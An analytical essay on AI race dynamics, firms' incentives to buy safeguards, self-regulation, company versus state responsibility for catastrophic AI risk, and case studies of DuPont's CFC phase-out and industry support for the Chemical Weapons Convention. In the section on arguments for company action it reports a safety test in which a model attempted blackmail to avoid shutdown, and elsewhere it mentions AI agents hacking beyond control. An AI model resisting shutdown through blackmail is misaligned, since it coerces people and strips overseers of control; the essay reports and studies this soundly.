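| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, a race is more dangerous when every team knows where the others stand, because a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single finish line, a prize that goes only to the winner, and an exact trade between safety and speed, all of which are contestable. Askell and colleagues note that firms entering a market late often do better than the pioneer, because they learn from its mistakes and copy its research. Where that is true, the large firm in the example buys the safeguard, because a delay does it little harm. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case firms race to stay ahead.

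The model does show that a dangerous race can happen without reckless or ignorant people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as seeing a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". He can believe that and still race, for the same reason Elon Musk has given for taking part.

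The danger is greater when firms disagree about a risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a winner's curse in which the firms that most underestimate a risk are the most likely to take it. If nine developers judge a system too dangerous to release and a tenth disagrees, the tenth can release it and expose the public to the risk.

### Whether a bigger disaster stops the race

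Two recent models disagree about whether competitors will slow down when the possible disaster is bad enough to ruin them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a choice between deploying a system now and waiting. In the model, the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares the two options, and its size has no effect on the decision.

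Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop at any moment, or pause. Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

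Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how these rates compare with λ, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace for good.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or they may pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
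- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the danger no longer makes sense, and pacing does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half the firms' top speed, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the danger is 0.9 and both firms would be better off pacing. But if its rival never slows, a leader that slows for a while earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint.

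The two models seem to differ mainly over whether one firm's restraint makes anyone safer. If a rival will cause the same disaster anyway, the size of the disaster is irrelevant to a firm deciding whether to hold back. If the leader's pace determines the danger, and a rival that catches up will also slow down, then the leader can gain by slowing down. Which model is more accurate probably depends on how many serious competitors there are. A leader with only one rival can hope that it will slow down too, but in a field of ten, a single firm that refuses can undo the others' restraint.

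Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information, because in their model secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm that hides its progress until release can race the whole time without its rival noticing. If it hides for a year while safety research moves at half its top speed, it emerges with a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems could close this information gap.

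The two models contradict each other because their rules differ. In the older model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to lower it. In the newer one, firms keep adjusting their safety levels, and each can punish the other for racing if it can detect it. Real developers release one system after another and watch each other constantly, which is closer to the newer model.

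The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so even those that slow down are judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. They slow down when the danger to their profits is large enough, regardless of how much more the public could lose. The result also depends on both firms knowing the safe level, which nobody knows for AI.

### When firms do more

Many industries could profit from cutting corners but mostly don't. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety for every company. The pressures in the worked example are real, but outside forces can change a firm's incentives.

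The simplest of these forces is customers, who will pay more for a safe product if they can tell it from an unsafe one. But they pay to protect themselves, and they bear only part of the loss in a catastrophe. If the firm's customers would suffer 1% of the $10 trillion loss, the safeguard is worth $10 million to all of them together, a tenth of its price. Each customer would also prefer that the others paid for it. And they would need to know about the danger beforehand, when past accidents are a poor guide to a catastrophe that may happen only once.

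The threat of regulation can give a firm a stronger reason to buy protection than its customers do, because a new law may cost the firm much more than customers would ever pay for protection. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that campaigning for a new law takes effort, so consumers no longer find it worthwhile if firms restrain themselves enough. Suppose the $50 billion firm faces a 50% chance of a law that would cost it $300 million, and buying the safeguard would reduce that chance to 10%. The firm then saves $120 million on average, on top of the $5 million from lower liability, which is enough to cover the cost of the safeguard.

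Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea using firms' actual releases of toxic chemicals rather than their promises to cut them. They used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that firms responded to the greater threat by cutting their releases. Membership is an indirect measure of that threat, since people who join such groups may also put pressure on companies in other ways, but the result fits the theory.

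However, a firm that wants to prevent a law needs to do only enough to prevent it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes persuaded all three to stop seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. That is reassuring if the programme does most of what the law would have done, but otherwise the public may end up with less protection than if the industry had done nothing.

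The threat also has to be believable. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally move to another country fairly easily, which weakens any one government's threats.

A shared reputation gives an industry another reason to regulate itself. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett call this a reputation commons. When the public can't tell one firm from another, an accident at any of them damages them all, but each firm still prefers to let the others pay for prevention. Suppose a disaster at the $50 billion firm would wipe $1 trillion off the value of its competitors. Its safeguard is then worth $100 million to them and $5 million to the firm itself, together just over its price. The industry as a whole should want the safeguard even though no single member would buy it, so the members have a reason to write common rules and punish anyone who breaks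 them. Without punishment, a firm could benefit from the shared reputation without paying to protect it. Askell and colleagues suggest that this is why self-regulation has worked better in American nuclear power, where a government regulator backs it, than in the chemical industry.

Some safeguards pay for themselves, so firms need no outside pressure to adopt them. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* lists this among the explanations people have offered for voluntary environmental work, since pollution may be a sign of waste and a factory that cuts pollution would then also cut waste.

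### Getting competitors to cooperate

Competitors can also try to solve the racing problem directly by all taking the same precautions, if antitrust law lets them. Askell and colleagues study this with a game between two companies, each of which either develops responsibly or doesn't. A company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is how likely a firm thinks the other is to cooperate. The firm gets a if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only the other does, and d if neither does.

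The delayed safeguard fits this game. Suppose two firms are worth $1.5 trillion each, and a disaster at either would ruin both. Each safeguard is then worth $150 million to each firm. If both firms buy one, both are delayed, so neither loses business to the other, and each gains $200 million. If only one firm buys, it loses $1.45 billion, while its rival takes the lost business and gains $1.65 billion. If neither buys, nothing changes.

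Trust alone won't make the firms cooperate, because even a firm that is certain its rival will buy the safeguard earns $1.65 billion by refusing and only $200 million by joining in. The payoffs have to change. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat so quickly that it gains only $100 million and its victim loses only $200 million. A firm then cooperates if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each firm would also lose $100 million when neither buys the safeguard, perhaps through a public backlash, that threshold falls to one-half.

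These changes correspond to the factors that Askell and colleagues say favour cooperation: more trust, a larger shared gain, less to lose from being cheated, less to gain from cheating, and a worse outcome if everyone cheats. The factors also affect one another. For example, if a firm sees that its rival has less to gain from cheating, it has more reason to trust that rival.

All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, so they had an interest in finding that companies could manage the problem themselves. But they accept that existing incentives are probably too weak, and they don't present cooperation as a substitute for law. They mostly assume that companies care only about profit, but they do this to study a bad case, not because they believe it, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. An owner or workforce that puts even a small value on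 strangers' lives would change the calculation in the worked example, because the $1 billion benefit is so much larger than the cost.

### Whether markets look further ahead than governments

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, argues that markets don't reward firms for reducing it because the benefits go to people all over the world and to later generations, few of whom will pay the firms. He makes a partial exception for AI and climate change, where very large companies do the risky work and can sometimes make money by reducing the danger. A firm that saves energy cuts both its bills and its emissions, and customers who want reliable AI products may pay for work that also makes later systems safer.

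The worked example supports him on the main point. Without liability, the firm captures almost none of the $1 billion benefit. With full liability, the small firm captures 0.5% and the large one 15%. The exception for AI is weaker than the one for climate. Saved energy is worth the same to a firm whatever its competitors do, whereas work on AI safety may cause it to fall behind them. Customers will also pay only for the kinds of safety they notice, such as fewer mistakes in their accounts, and they don't notice whether a model would help a stranger design a pathogen.

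The opposing view is that firms are more far-sighted than elected governments. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, including those that will come long after the present managers have left. The head of a timber company who owns shares in it and retires next year has a reason not to cut down the young trees, because the share price would drop immediately. A politician in a final term has no similar stake to sell.

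In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that give more weight to the future are more likely to pace themselves. Grey and Segerie claim that in real firms, quarterly pressure from investors leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years, but they don't test this claim.

Even a perfectly far-sighted share price leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe, because it reflects the firm's future profits, not other people's losses, and can't fall below zero. The timber company looks after its trees because it owns them, but a firm doesn't own most of what a catastrophe would destroy. Investors also discount the future. At 8% a year, a loss 30 years away counts for about a tenth as much, so the large firm's $150 million gain shrinks to $15 million and the firm declines the safeguard even if there is no delay. A share price also can't reflect dangers that investors don't know about.

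Governments have reason to count far more of the loss than firms do, but often fail to act on it. A government that cared only about its own citizens, and expected them to suffer a quarter of the $10 trillion, would value the safeguard at $250 million and should pay for it. Shulman and Thornley apply this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis to the United States. Drawing on published estimates, they put at 17% or more the chance that a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster kills at least 5 billion people over the next century. That gives an American alive today about a 1% risk of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

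Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that those estimates are partly guesswork, and the estimates may be too high for the coming decade. But they find that the government should spend much more on prevention even if it gives no weight to future generations, and their conclusion holds even if only part of the risk is real. Voters' own safety would justify the spending, yet their government doesn't do it, so short terms of office may well be part of the explanation.

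Far-sighted investors are therefore most useful where a government has already made the harm expensive for the firm. If a law will start charging a company in ten years for the risks it creates, the company's share price can fall today.

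## Whether companies should take on this role

Firms' own incentives lead them to supply too little protection against catastrophe. Whether the public should want them to do more depends on what they would do. A company has a duty not to cause a catastrophe. For example, a developer that finds its model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent shouldn't sell the model in that state. Nearly everyone accepts this duty, and a company needs nobody's permission to fulfil it. It is far more controversial for a company to decide how much risk other people should bear.

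In practice a company can't fulfil the duty without making some decisions of this kind, because no powerful technology is perfectly safe. A company that releases a model has judged the remaining danger acceptable, and the people exposed to it had no say. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes Anthropic's reply that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That may be true, but it doesn't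 explain why the company is entitled to take the remaining risk on everyone's behalf.

### Four arguments for company action

The most straightforward argument for companies to act is that anyone who learns their own product could cause mass death should act without waiting for orders. AI developers usually learn this before anyone else because they test models before release, so on this argument they should act first. Goldstein gives examples of such test results in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that one of its models had attempted blackmail in a safety test to avoid being shut down. In February 2026 it said that another could help people trying to develop chemical weapons.

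The argument is sound but limited, because a company can share what it knows. Once it has given its test results to a competent regulator, it no longer has this reason to decide alone.

Speed is another reason for companies to take on this role. If a new danger can appear within months and a law takes years, a company that can change its product within days should act until the law is in place. Goldstein points out that the leading developers release powerful models every few months while Washington is deadlocked. But governments can act quickly when they don't need a new law. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model days after its release on June 9, 2026. Anthropic still had the chance to act earlier, before the public had the model.

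A third argument is that a company can apply the same safeguards to its customers in every country, so it should provide protection that governments could only achieve by treaty. A pandemic can spread across the world, while national laws mostly stop at the border. But a company's safeguards cover only its own products. Goldstein describes Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese start-ups used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude model. A rival can use such conversations to copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards.

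Governments can also affect people in other countries through the companies on their territory. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, the day after Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted its restrictions.

Goldstein argues that companies are the last resort because the danger is urgent, neither the US government nor any international body will control it in time, and only the companies creating it can contain it. They may therefore have to be the technology's "gamekeepers". He wants Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI to form a coalition with common rules on reporting, testing and security, and to pay jointly for an independent research platform. He counts only about 1,100 AI safety researchers worldwide. He calls the plan a long shot that may be impossible.

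The premise that only companies can contain the danger is true in a narrow sense, because only they can change their models, but a government can order them to do so. The premise that governments will not act in time is a forecast, and some evidence already points against it. California and the European Union require frontier developers to publish risk frameworks, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the US midterm elections in November 2026 favoured candidates who back AI regulation. These developments are modest compared with the danger Goldstein describes, so his argument still has force. But it justifies companies standing in for governments only temporarily, and a company that relies on it should be helping governments to take over.

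### Mandate and conflict of interest

The most basic objection is that nobody elected the companies. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute argues in Open Forum's *Gods and demons* that a state exists to serve all its people and, in a democracy, answers to them, which gives it a legitimacy that a company can't have. A company answers to its owners, and sometimes only to a few of them. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) notes that many technology firms have two classes of shares, which let a founder keep control even after selling much of the company. It also describes technology billionaires' recurring claim that they can solve the world's problems as long as nobody holds them to account.

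Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, makes the broader case in her book *The Tech Coup* that the powers of the state have moved to companies without the checks on those powers. In an interview about the book, Stanford HAI's *The Tech Coup* (2024), she describes companies that sell spyware once available only to intelligence services, companies that attack hackers across borders to defend their clients, and Elon Musk deciding who in Ukraine could use Starlink.

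The best reply to the objection that companies lack a mandate is that refusing to do something dangerous isn't governing. A company doesn't need a mandate to decline to sell a weapon, just as a pharmacist doesn't need one to turn away a suspicious customer. Governments don't have a mandate from everyone at risk either, since only Americans elect the US government, but its decisions on AI could affect people everywhere. These arguments work well for a company that holds a product back, but less well for one that releases a dangerous product, because doing so exposes other people to the risk. An elected government is an imperfect judge of that risk, but at least some of the people affected can vote it out.

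Schaake's remedies would deal with part of the problem. She would make a company that acts on a government's behalf as accountable as the government itself, so that police who are barred from hacking a suspect's phone couldn't hire a firm to do it. She would also give legislators their own independent technology experts, which would weaken the argument that only companies know enough to decide.

Even a company with a mandate would have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares, so all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Anthropic created the trust as a counterweight. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has the power to appoint the company's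 board.

Such structures are the best reply to the charge, because they give some control to people whose job is to protect the public. They help only if those people are independent enough to use that control. Bret Taylor chairs both OpenAI and the foundation that is supposed to oversee it. Governments also have conflicts of interest, especially when they want a military advantage from the same technology.

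### Private arms control and the case for law

AI developers are now building something like a private system of arms control. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) starts from an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The manager would design tests of Claude's capabilities in these areas and respond when dangerous requests increase. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post for biological and chemical risks.

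Sofi compares these employees to the officers who verify that countries are keeping to a treaty. Those officers answer to governments, whereas the companies' specialists answer to a chief executive who faces competition and can overrule or dismiss them. The obvious body to check the specialists' work is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. It wants to work with AI companies, but it can't make them hand over their test results. Sofi also thinks the companies concentrate on engineered pandemics and pay less attention to chemical and radiological attacks, which would kill fewer people but are easier to carry out.

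One reply is that the companies aren't displacing any treaty, because none covers their models. If Anthropic sacked its chemical weapons specialist, the OPCW would gain no new powers and Claude would probably be more dangerous. That is a good reason to keep the specialists, but it doesn't justify keeping their findings private. A company could voluntarily send them to the OPCW, with suitable precautions against leaks. Sofi would require the whole industry to disclose such findings to an expert outside body.

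He also fears that the companies will finish building their private system before governments act. The experiments on environmental rules described earlier give some support to the worry that voluntary action weakens demand for law.

However, voluntary measures can give legislators something to copy. Developers were publishing safety frameworks before California and the European Union required them. Some companies also campaign for stricter rules. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models. On the other side, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* describes Leading the Future, a group with ties to OpenAI that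 has raised more than $50 million to back candidates who favour weaker regulation. Anthropic barred the use of its first $20 million in federal elections, so that money could not be used for the same kind of influence.

The reply therefore depends on how strongly a company supports binding rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, saying that such promises don't work unless competitors make them too. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group whose analysis Sofi quotes, answered that a company with this view should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic had done less than its own reasoning implied it should.

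### Whether warnings of extinction are self-serving

Companies' warnings about their own products have made many people suspicious. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) and *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) both treat the warnings as advertising for a powerful product. The timing has encouraged this view. *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) notes that in June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea of a worldwide slowdown, days after it filed to go public. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) connects the September warnings with the midterm elections and the two companies' planned stock market listings.

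The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* traces this kind of marketing back to 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous for general release. OpenAI later released the model and nothing terrible happened. The column compares this with Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model. The comparison is loose because Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, evidence that the column itself calls unsettling.

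Others suspect a political motive. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he claims that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. A rule's design is a better test of this accusation than its proposer's motives. A rule that applies only to the few largest developers can hardly keep start-ups out, while one that requires every developer to have an expensive licence could. Another critic in the same article says Amodei has turned the public against AI and so made it harder to build data centres, which, if true, means that his warnings are harming the industry.

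Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* gives the best defence of the companies' sincerity. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Even if the true share is nearer the 38% quoted earlier, a company sales campaign would not easily explain so much worry.

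Several of the executives were also worried about AI before they had AI products to sell. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, Altman warned about superintelligence ten months before he started OpenAI, and Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. People have also been willing to lose money over this concern. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024.

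This evidence makes it very unlikely that executives' warnings are purely a marketing plot. It is weaker evidence against the suspicion that they sincerely fear the technology but choose when and how to say so with their business in mind, for example to attract investors.

Some critics worry about the effect of the warnings even if they are sincere. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, including military systems that kill people today. Heidy Khlaaf makes a similar complaint in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks Anthropic's safety policy has always prioritised distant catastrophes over ordinary harms. Prospect adds that journalists tend to treat industry insiders as the experts and dismiss outside critics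 as sceptics.

The best reply is that present and future dangers often overlap. The Associated Press lists uncontrolled hacking by AI agents among the issues neglected because of talk of extinction, but such hacking is also early evidence that developers can lose control of their systems. Outside testing and mandatory incident reports would help with both problems. But they would do little about a data centre's water use or a lawful military strike, and a focus on extinction may well reduce attention to these issues.

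### Who pays for safety research

Companies also fund outside safety research, including work by people who might criticise them. The older funds are small. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023 to pay for independent research and standard tests of what models can do. The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute created, has more than £27 million ($34 million). OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, a little over a fifth of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts the project's typical grants at £50,000 to £1 million, in fields from cryptography to economics.

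The newer pledges are far larger, but their purposes are much broader. The OpenAI Foundation, whose 26% stake in the company is worth about $130 billion, promised in October 2025 to spend $25 billion on health and what it calls AI resilience. It set no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* explains that resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people. In March 2026 the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion that year. In 2024 it paid out only about $7.6 million, of which nearly $2 million went to two AI safety grants, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $1 billion is more than 130 times the 2024 total, but it also has to cover medical research and community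 programmes.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a public benefit fund that will receive 5% of its shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, calculates that these shares would be worth $100 billion if the company reaches a value of $2 trillion. But Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as help with AI's effects on jobs. Outside safety researchers may therefore receive little of the money.

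The usual worry about such funding is that recipients will hesitate to criticise a donor whose next grant they need. OpenAI says its money has no influence on how the Alignment Project chooses research, and a government institute runs the selection. This arrangement guards against a company picking friendly researchers, but it does less to address researchers who soften findings in the hope of another grant or who need the company's models to do their work.

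Money can also create dependence indirectly. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers the writer Kevin Bass's claim that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, including Anthropic's, ultimately relies on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion. METR says it refuses money from AI developers, though it accepts free use of their models, and Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit. Protos did not check the accusation. Even if the claimed funding links are real, they establish only a possible motive. To show bias, Bass would need evidence that METR judges Anthropic more gently than it judges companies in which its donors hold no shares.

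The foundations' own wealth creates a clearer conflict of interest. If a long pause in development cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose $13 billion on its stake, equal to 13 years of giving at $1 billion a year. Trustees who want the foundation's money to do the most good would have a respectable reason to oppose the pause.

Donors would have less influence over researchers who received a large sum at the start and didn't have to seek renewals. Another option is for a public body to spend the proceeds of a compulsory levy on developers. Goldstein's research platform would need some such protection, since he wants the companies to fund it without being able to interfere.

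### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest division of responsibility leaves risk reduction to companies and keeps the state out. Trump has come close to this position by dismissing talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax and preferring a voluntary White House Accord to new regulation. This arrangement makes full use of companies' speed and knowledge, but it also lets each company decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and nothing stops one company from taking more risk than its rivals.

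In the opposite arrangement, the state decides and firms comply, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. This gives the decision to people voters can remove. It works badly if officials understand the technology less than the companies do, and worse if the government wants to do something dangerous. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over two uses the company refused to allow, fully autonomous lethal strikes and mass surveillance of Americans. Wroe sums up the Pentagon's view as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it". He finds that defensible for now where elected civilians oversee the military, but not once AI is used throughout civil life.

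A state can limit the risk a company may impose on the public without having the power to order the company to go up to that limit. The state would then be able to overrule a company that is too reckless, but not one that is more cautious than the law requires. The drawback is that a cautious company could deny its government something useful in an emergency.

The third proposal gives firms a formal role in governance. After the Pentagon dispute, Altman raised the possibility of nationalising advanced AI and concluded that governments and companies may need a closer partnership. Wroe also expects new forms of partnership, though he doesn't say how they would work. Altman has suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites.

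A seat could give companies a right to be heard or a right to vote. Officials need to hear from the people who build and test the models, and Sofi's proposed channel to the OPCW is one way to arrange that. A vote would let companies help set the limits on their own conduct, and so bring their conflict of interest into the body meant to control it. Companies could instead be required to give evidence and answer questions, while officials who own no shares in them decide how much risk is acceptable.

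## Case studies of the refrigerant, chemical and nuclear power industries

In theory, firms protect the public better when they expect a law, when their rivals have to take the same precautions, or when one firm's accident would damage them all. Four cases from older industries show how far this holds in practice. In two, companies supported international treaties, one on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and the other on chemical weapons. In the other two, the American nuclear and chemical industries wrote rules for themselves after serious accidents.

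### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap and non-toxic, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and make insulating foam. DuPont sold them under the name Freon and had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chlorine is a catalyst in this reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the sun's ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and harm people and other living things.

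*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont at first resisted regulation of CFCs. DuPont and other producers spent $3–5 million on academic research into the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. A spokesman also warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans.

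In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, stopped using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large companies followed. The US government then banned most aerosol uses, while European governments refused to. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and their spare capacity kept inflation-adjusted CFC prices flat for more than a decade. DuPont learned from this that a national ban hurts domestic producers when their foreign competitors are exempt.

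In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to restrict the other uses too, and DuPont helped organise a lobby group to resist. The pressure soon eased, because new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2–4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to sell while CFCs remained legal.

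The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 revived the debate over CFCs, although scientists didn't yet know what had caused the hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that the United States would impose strict regulation unless the industry acted. Senior managers accepted the assessment, and in September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000.

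In March 1988 an international panel reported that the northern hemisphere had lost 1.7–3% of its ozone, and up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's annual CFC sales at $600 million. The decision was risky because DuPont said substitutes for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

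DuPont said that science alone had driven the decision, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. That may be true of that week, but the company had understood the commercial side since 1986. It expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs. At five times the price, revenue holds steady even if customers buy 80% less. The substitutes cost more to make, but DuPont still expected better profit margins because few other firms could produce them. Customers would pay such prices only if they couldn't buy CFCs, so DuPont needed a law, and it needed that law to apply abroad so that European producers wouldn't take its customers again.

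Critics have suggested that expiring patents were the real motive. A hostile campaign report titled *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, as saying that the industry backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the phase-out would let companies sell more profitable compounds. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part. Commercial motives could explain support for the treaty even without the patents, since CFCs had been barely profitable for years.

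DuPont got only part of what it hoped for. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the US then brought its deadline forward to the end of 1995. But Congress also taxed the windfall profits from restricted supply and limited some of the substitutes, which also damaged the ozone layer, though less. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, and so bought no substitutes from DuPont.

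INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school case, asks why the company didn't act in the early 1970s. Probably it was because DuPont would have had to give up a growing business, with nothing to sell in its place, over a theory that scientists had not confirmed. By 1988, keeping its promise to stop would cost the company much less. DuPont's support made the treaty easier to agree, but it came only after about twelve years of resistance, once the company expected regulation anyway.

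### The chemical industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have commercial uses, so inspectors have to visit private factories as well as military sites. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 member companies had more than 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals, supported the treaty for over a decade, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Trade groups for smaller chemical makers, drug companies and biotechnology firms also supported ratification. Remillard (1997), in *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that one executive of the association complained that senators always acted surprised to find his industry behind the treaty.

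The treaty placed a fairly light burden on the large companies, mainly paperwork and inspections, because they had no lawful trade in nerve agents to lose. They had also helped to limit both requirements. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Ratify the Chemical Weapons Treaty as a Force Against Terrorism* says that the industry was closely involved in the negotiations to protect American business interests, and that the association supported ratification as a result. The Department of Commerce later tested its draft reporting forms on companies and revised them after the association commented.

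Reputation may have been another reason. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to industry figures in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Supporting a ban on chemical weapons was an inexpensive way to look responsible. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran, citing an article of the treaty that requires countries to cooperate in the peaceful uses of chemistry.

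The most serious business objection concerned trade secrets, because an inspector who can confirm that a plant isn't making a weapon may also learn how it makes its products. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (April 1997) argued, based on trial inspections the US government had sponsored, that companies stood to lose confidential information. It also claimed that as many as 8,000 companies might have to file reports, while supporters of the treaty expected it to affect about 2,000.

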